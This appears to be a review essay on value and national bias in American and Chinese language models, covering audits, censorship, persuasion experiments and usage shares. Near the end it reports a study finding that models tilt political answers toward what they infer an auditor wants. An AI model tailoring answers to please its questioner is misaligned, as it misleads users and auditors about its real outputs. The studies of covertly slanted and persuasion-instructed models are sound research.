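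Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the cause because the companies do not publish their training data. They suggest English-heavy training text, which is also Yang's explanation. Two other possible causes they suggest are Chinese developers' use of American models' output as training data and post-training that rewards harmlessness.

The result is awkward for Beijing whichever explanation is right. China's 2025 standard does not test moral outlook, so a model can pass it while judging divorce as an American would. Keeping ChatGPT out of China would also do little to reduce this kind of bias if people used DeepSeek or Qwen instead.

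### Taking sides between countries

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested models for loyalty to countries and looked for the stage of training at which it appears. In seven families of small open models, they compared each base model, which has had only pre-training, with the chat model its developer made from it. In a typical scenario, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace and is shot down, and the two governments disagree about whether the incursion was an accident. The model must choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and order, used 28 pairs of countries, and ran everything in English, French and Chinese. Of 79 scenarios, they kept the 31 in which models usually named different countries in answer to the two questions, as a real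 preference would require.

They read off the probability that the model gave to each answer and reported the result in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(probability of choosing China ÷ probability of choosing the other country)

A score of zero means no preference, and raising *e* to the power of the score gives the odds in China's favour. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored -0.15 in English, or odds of about 0.86 to 1, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1, a probability of 95 percent. Post-training raised the score by 3.06, which multiplied the odds by about 21.

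The three Western families, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma, moved against China by 0.72 to 2.04. Three of the four Chinese families moved towards China, while 01.AI's Yi moved slightly away. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Baichuan and Zhipu's GLM finished close to neutral, so a general claim that Chinese models favour China would rest on Qwen alone.

These scores give Chinese scholars some support, because they show Western models siding against China in disputes where the facts were the same for both sides. They are also evidence against the idea that such loyalties simply come from internet text. They do not show that anyone intended the slant, since developers adjust their models to be helpful or harmless, and a preference between countries could be a side effect.

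The study has serious limits. Its models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots, which may behave differently. Six of the seven model families shifted toward their maker's side, but this could be luck, since seven tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that lopsided one time in eight. Base models are not trained to answer questions, so a forced choice may fail to reveal a latent bias in them. The preferences also depend on the format. When Qwen could reason for a sentence or two before answering, its score fell to +0.84, or about 2.3 to 1, and its actual choices split almost evenly. Under the same conditions, Gemma's lean against China grew much stronger.

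Haslett and colleagues and Bladon and Bent both tested Qwen 2.5, though in different sizes. Its answers about morality looked American, while its answers about disputes between states favored China, so both studies can be right. A Chinese company could produce this combination by correcting a model's answers about China without considering its answers on moral questions such as casual sex, although neither study tested this explanation.

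### How much the maker's country matters

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl et al., 2026) makes the broadest claim about how a model's origin affects its values. Buyl and colleagues compared how favourably models describe prominent people and concluded that the answers reflect the dominant ideology of the developer's country. By their account, Chinese models favour centralised governance and Western models favour liberal-democratic values.

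Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, looked for this pattern in Swiss politics. He gave 66 models from five countries a questionnaire for Swiss election candidates and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models clustered to the left of the parliamentary average, and the developer's country did not predict a model's position. This result is compatible with the earlier finding if the developer's country matters mainly for questions about states and their leaders, since a Chinese regulator, for example, has little reason to control a model's answers about a Swiss minimum wage.

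Models' behaviour was also weakly related to their origin in a translation test. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour" without naming the language. The four Chinese models behaved alike and usually picked a language without comment or with a reference to some conflict, while GPT-5 and Claude translated less often and gave vaguer reasons. But when GPT-5 did switch language, its choices were closer to those of the Chinese models than to those of the other American models. Russian was the most common target language for nearly every model, regardless of origin.

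Another study also found a bias against Russian. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) hid contradictory facts in collections of news articles in two languages and asked twelve models to retrieve the answer. The models almost always reported one version without mentioning the conflict, and they tended to ignore the version in Russian. This partly supports Putin's complaint that AI neglects Russian sources, but Chinese models showed the same tendency as Western ones.

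### Results that change with the test

Barmettler also gave flagship models the official booklets for 48 real Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. Most of them agreed more with centrist parties, although they had agreed most with the left on the questionnaire. A model's position on one test did not predict its position on the other. Some models also voted differently depending on the language. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four national languages 98 percent of the time, but Mistral did so half the time.

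The ranking of models can depend on the language of the test. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass, a popular ideology questionnaire, in English, Spanish and French. When the language changed from English, the order reversed in four or five of the ten possible pairs of models, though some of those pairs were nearly tied to begin with. An auditor who tests only in English could still misjudge which of two models is more left-wing in Spanish.

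Researchers disagree about whether prompting a model in a country's language brings its answers closer to that country's opinions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the choice of language can steer models significantly. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four leading models on 101 World Values Survey questions and found almost no benefit. Changing the language alone moved GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3 slightly further from local opinion on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly closer. Asking the models to predict how someone from the country would answer worked better for all except Claude, for which it was no better than asking it to play such a person. The models can therefore predict foreign opinion more accurately than their default answers reflect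 it.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much of an audit's result is noise. They used ten survey questions to place models on a well-known map of national cultures, whose axes run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. Ten of their twelve models gave enough answers to be placed, and all ten, including four Chinese models, fell in the self-expression half, towards the Western countries. But in 42 percent of the cases they could check, rewording the prompt or repeating it with a new random seed moved a model's answer by more than the typical difference between models. Changing the prompt's tone moved one model as far on the map as some countries are from each other.

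Another weakness of questionnaires is that the answers may not predict which values take priority in practice, even for people. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people from Chinese, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean communities to fill in a standard values questionnaire, then rank the values that mattered in concrete situations, such as a family dispute. The questionnaire predicted the order of a person's priorities 53 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. A model's questionnaire score may also be a poor predictor of the advice it gives.

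Different research teams, using different questionnaires and models, have found a general lean towards Western moral values, so the lean is probably real. Measurements of a model's exact position, and of small differences between two models, are much less reliable.

### Censorship and propaganda in Chinese models

Chinese rules require models to refuse some questions, so audits of Chinese models have to examine what the models leave out as well as what they say. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, political scientists at American universities, compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and more often inaccurate.

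*Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) tested whether this behaviour persists when foreign companies adapt a Chinese model. It used 300 questions on subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, taken from a practice test that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published for developers. Seventeen Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7 percent of the questions, compared with 5.8 percent for four versions of Meta's Llama and 11.7 percent for four models that Japanese companies had built from Qwen. Retraining had apparently removed most of the reticence but not all of it, which matters to every national project that starts from Qwen. The method only counts stock phrases such as "I cannot answer", so it would miss a fluent reply that follows the official line.

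For *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Huang, Lin and colleagues at Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University turned 1,200 news stories into general questions without names or places. They put the questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in three language versions. GPT-4o then graded the 7,200 answers for Chinese state propaganda and hostility to the United States.

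| Language of the question | Propaganda, DeepSeek-R1 | Propaganda, o3-mini-high | Anti-US, DeepSeek-R1 | Anti-US, o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese (mainland) | 6.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Traditional Chinese (Taiwan) | 2.4% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| English | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0% |

The two models clearly differ in their hostility to the United States. The language of the question affected the amount of propaganda more than the choice of model did, and the American model produced more of it when asked in Simplified Chinese than DeepSeek did in Traditional Chinese. This suggests that some of the propaganda comes from the Chinese text both models learned from. The grading was strict, since a faint trace on any one of five criteria was enough for the label. Only one person checked a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts.

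*Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025), from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The United States competes in this market and Taiwan is a target of Chinese pressure, so both governments had reasons to look for this result. Pan and Xu, and Ito and Takaguchi, are academics and writers with less at stake, and their findings are consistent with those of the two governments.

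Together these audits show that China's rules do not produce neutral models. None of the audits was designed to detect a Western slant, so they neither support nor weaken the charge against Western models. Huang and colleagues graded answers for hostility to the United States but not to China, and CAISI used American models as the standard of comparison. An audit that counted misleading American narratives in the same way would be a fair test of the Chinese complaint.

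### Whether national models match local values better

The case for sovereign AI as a defence of values assumes that a locally built model will express local values. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of this assumption. It compared six Indian models, including Sarvam-M, with six global ones. On the same kind of cultural map that Nguyen and Ahmad used, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any of the Indian models was, at least with the default English prompt.

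They also selected 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. No Indian model leaned significantly towards Indian opinion, and three leaned towards American opinion. Sarvam-M leaned further towards American opinion than its Mistral base model did. Extra training on Indian text did not reliably teach Indian customs either. Sarvam-M scored 79 percent on questions about them, and the original Mistral model scored 81 percent. The study covers mostly small models adapted from foreign ones. The models that Sarvam and BharatGen later trained from scratch would be a better test of full independence.

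Wedgwood and colleagues included three local models: the Emirati Jais 2 for Arabic, YandexGPT 5 Lite for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. When asked to predict how people in a country would answer, GPT-5.4 moved much closer to local opinion than any of the three did, and Jais moved slightly away from it. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the score measures improvement over each model's own default answers in English, so a local model that started close to local opinion would have less room to improve. The local models were also far smaller than the other models.

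In a study of East and Southeast Asia, Yao and colleagues found that both regional and general models came closer to a community's values when told whom to represent, but still matched them less well than a random sample of the community's members did. The models were better at reproducing what people believe their community thinks than what those people think themselves, and they matched the views of adults under 45 better than those of older adults. Differences between groups within one country were sometimes as large as those between countries, so "local values" are hard to match even for a developer who sincerely tries.

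Some developers may not want their models to match public opinion. Agarwal and colleagues used a survey question about whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Of the Indians surveyed, 53 percent called it somewhat or very good, while Sarvam-M put 98 percent of its probability on "very bad". By the audit's standard, this is a failure of cultural alignment, but India's elected government might welcome it.

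## Experiments on whether biased models change what people think

The third premise of the Chinese claim is that using a slanted model changes what people think. Researchers have tested this with experiments in which people read a model's text, chat with it or write with its help, and then report their opinions. Audits cannot test this premise because they involve no users.

The experiments differ in what the researchers told the model to do. In some, they told it to persuade the user. In others, they gave it hidden instructions to favour one side while it answered questions or helped with a task. A few used an ordinary model with whatever slant its developer had left in it, and only these test the claim about unintended bias. Experiments with models told to persuade are relevant to deliberate cognitive warfare. Their effects are also larger, so citing them as evidence about everyday use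 of ChatGPT exaggerates the danger.

### Ordinary models

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read summaries about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. Some read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the team had asked to write as a historian and teacher. They then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), the opinions of Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 and those of GPT-4o's readers averaged 3.57, although the AI summaries were factually accurate.

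The difference of 0.1 is 2.5 percent of the scale's range. When the team asked GPT-4o for a liberal framing, the difference rose to 0.21, so the default slant had about half the effect of a deliberate one. The default effect was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline, so the result shows that the two sources lead to different opinions, but not which one is slanted. Participants answered immediately after reading. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* quotes Karell as saying that the modest effects "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts, but the experiment did not test this.

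In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six models, five American and one Chinese (DeepSeek V3.1). Three quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest chatted about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 percent of the people who had them said their views had changed. On a scale of 0 to 10, the average person's answers moved by 0.94 points on American political issues and by 1.30 on rules for chatbots. These figures count movement in any direction, including the random variation when people answer the same question twice, so they do not measure a shift of the whole group towards one side.

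The six models did not differ significantly in their influence, which suggests that DeepSeek poses no greater risk than ChatGPT to Americans discussing taxes or voting rules. But the proposals did not concern China, the topic on which audits have found DeepSeek to be slanted. Comparing the models also cannot reveal a bias they all share, and they all seem to share American moral values.

To judge whether the models' influence was beneficial, Hewitt and his co-authors compared it with that of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, questions experts and debates in small groups. They found that opinions tended to move in the same direction in both settings, and they take this as a sign that the models' influence was broadly beneficial. They concede that this standard comes from Western liberal democracy, so a Chinese critic need not accept it.

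The best evidence from outside the West concerns writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and a request to a boss for leave. Just over half of them received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The researchers did not tell the model to sound American, but its first suggestion to Indians was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

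With the suggestions, Indian and American texts became more alike. Their average cosine similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and Indians moved further towards the Americans' natural style than Americans did towards theirs. A program that guessed the writer's nationality was right 91 percent of the time on unaided texts and 84 percent on assisted ones. Indians who described Diwali without help often mentioned religious rituals, while those who used the suggestions tended to write more generally about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

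The experiment did not measure beliefs. The suggestions may also have changed what Indians chose to write about, but the groups were too small to be sure. Among Indians without suggestions, 54 percent picked an Indian public figure, compared with 44 percent of those with them. Sushi was the favourite food in three texts written with suggestions and in none written without them, while the share who wrote about Christmas barely differed, at 12.5 percent without suggestions and 13.9 percent with them. The similarity scores come from thousands of overlapping pairs of texts by only 118 people, so they are less certain than the reported significance tests imply. However, the Indian participants worked on an English-language platform for online tasks and may have known American habits better than most Indians, which would make the measured effect too small.

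No comparable experiment covered here includes people in China. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) recruited 1,100 people in ten countries, including India, Nigeria and Egypt, but it studied how human a chatbot should seem. Its researchers dropped a planned Chinese sample because they could not access the model's API from China. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) asked people in China how much they trust DeepSeek and ChatGPT, but did not test whether the models' answers change their views.

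### Models with a hidden slant

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, used hidden instructions to make liberal, conservative and neutral versions of GPT-3.5. They assigned one version to each of 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. In one task, participants asked the model about obscure political topics. In another, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They drafted a budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it.

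People from both parties moved towards the model's position. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. The conservative version emphasised the safety of citizens and the liberal version emphasised a more equitable society, but their rhetorical techniques did not differ significantly.

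This fits the Chinese argument that values can enter unnoticed through what looks like plain information. When participants asked about the obscure topics, four in five began with a question like "What is this?", and only about 6 percent asked for the model's opinion. But the slant was much cruder than an ordinary model's, since the team also told the model what to favour on particular topics. On the topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral version moved supporters of both parties in a liberal direction. That could be because of the model's default slant, or because participants learned more about the topic.

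A biased model can also change people's opinions while helping them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer, and in a survey afterwards their opinions had shifted. The Indian writers who accepted GPT-4o's phrases might therefore have changed their opinions as well as their style, but nobody surveyed their opinions.

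### Models told to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger study with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They told each model which position to argue for, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group. When the team contacted some participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

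Tailoring mattered little, although Huang and Yao had warned of propaganda tailored to each group. Giving a model information about the user added only 0.4 points on average. Facts, or what looked like facts, worked better. Models told to supply information were 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

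A hostile operator would not need a leading model. A version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters, which anyone can download, moved opinions by about 6 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can also beat skilled human persuaders in written conversation. These results make it reasonable to fear deliberate cognitive warfare if the operator can get people to talk to the model. The British participants were paid to take part, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

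### Noticing a slant and being warned of one

Many users do not notice even a heavy slant. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54 percent of the people who used a slanted model recognised it as biased, and they shifted about as much as those who did not. The sample was small for this comparison, so noticing may still help a little. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected on some measures, but they may have differed from the others in other ways too.

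Being told a model's nationality does not seem to protect people from being persuaded either. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 Americans debate with a chatbot introduced as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's opinion. Average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25 to 36 on a 100-point scale. The label made no detectable difference, although participants began with less trust in the Chinese model's good intentions. The sample was large enough to rule out a big difference between the labels, but not a small one. The experiment had no group without a persuasive conversation, so part of the rise may have other causes, but this does not affect the comparison between labels.

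Nobody told the participants that the Chinese chatbot had an agenda, and explicit warnings appear to work better than a label. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers told some of 2,144 Americans that ChatGPT was biased before it debated economic policy with them, and the warning made it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result when people first read the chatbot's actual instructions to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning before the conversation also reduced the chatbot's influence.

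All three experiments tested models that were instructed to persuade. If a slant is unintended, a company has no such instructions to disclose, which leaves only general warnings, and these have a drawback. In the experiment on economic policy, ChatGPT was told to stay truthful and argue for the consensus among economists, so the warning made people less receptive to expert opinion.

### Who uses Western and Chinese models

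The effect on a whole country depends on which models its people use and how many people use them. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) uses data from Microsoft products to estimate that 16.3 percent of people worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Its estimates were 28.3 percent for the United States and 64 percent for the United Arab Emirates.

Most of this use goes to American companies. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, tracked visits to the websites of leading models and found that American ones received about 93 percent of visits worldwide in August 2025. After DeepSeek R1 was released earlier that year, the Chinese share rose from 3 to 13 percent in two months. Chinese models passed 20 percent in 11 countries and gained most in developing countries and those close to China. These figures exclude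 phone apps and models that organisations run on their own servers.

Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. Few people in Europe use DeepSeek, so the Chinese public has much less contact with American chatbots than Europeans do. Chinese users are therefore less exposed to American models' slant on disputes between countries, but they still encounter the moral values that Chinese and American models share.

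### A hypothetical effect on national opinion

A made-up example shows how these quantities combine. Suppose that a model leans to one side on some issue, and take the following values.

| Input | Assumed value | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the model | 30% | 28.3% of Americans used any generative AI in late 2025 |
| Users who discuss the issue with it | 10% | None in these studies |
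| Immediate shift in their opinion, on a 100-point scale | 5 points | About 2.5 for ordinary GPT-4o summaries; 11.8 for GPT-4o told to persuade |
| Part of the shift that lasts | 40% | 36 to 42% after a month, for GPT-4o told to persuade |

Average shift = 0.30 × 0.10 × 5 × 0.40 = 0.06 points

In this example, 3 percent of the population shift by a lasting 2 points and no one else changes, so the average shift is 0.06 points. Using the 2.5 points that Shu and colleagues measured for an ordinary model, the average would be 0.03 points. An opinion poll could not detect either shift.

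Repeated use could make the effect larger. If the same users return to the issue every month, and 40 percent of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation, the surviving shift approaches 5 × 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 3.3 points, and the national average rises to 0.1. If they return weekly and the shift fades at the same monthly rate, the surviving shift approaches 19 points and the average nearly 0.6. This assumes that the fiftieth conversation moves a person as much as the first, which is unlikely, and none of these experiments followed people for longer than a month.

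If schools required every pupil to discuss the issue with the same model, the first two inputs would both be 100 percent, and a single conversation would leave an average shift of 2 points among pupils, about 33 times the original figure. Children may also have less settled opinions than the adults in these experiments.

The true effect could also be smaller, because people outside the laboratory hear competing arguments and models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned towards Democrats under standard audit prompts, partly because they inferred that the questioner wanted such answers. A user who seems to hold other views may get less of that slant.

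None of these studies traces a change in a country's opinion to a model's default slant. *Large Means Left* (2025), an audit built around a German federal election, comes closest. It found that models leaned left while the election result looked very different, and concluded that the models were probably not a main influence on the vote. The researchers could not estimate a smaller influence because they did not know how much voters use models for political information or trust the answers.
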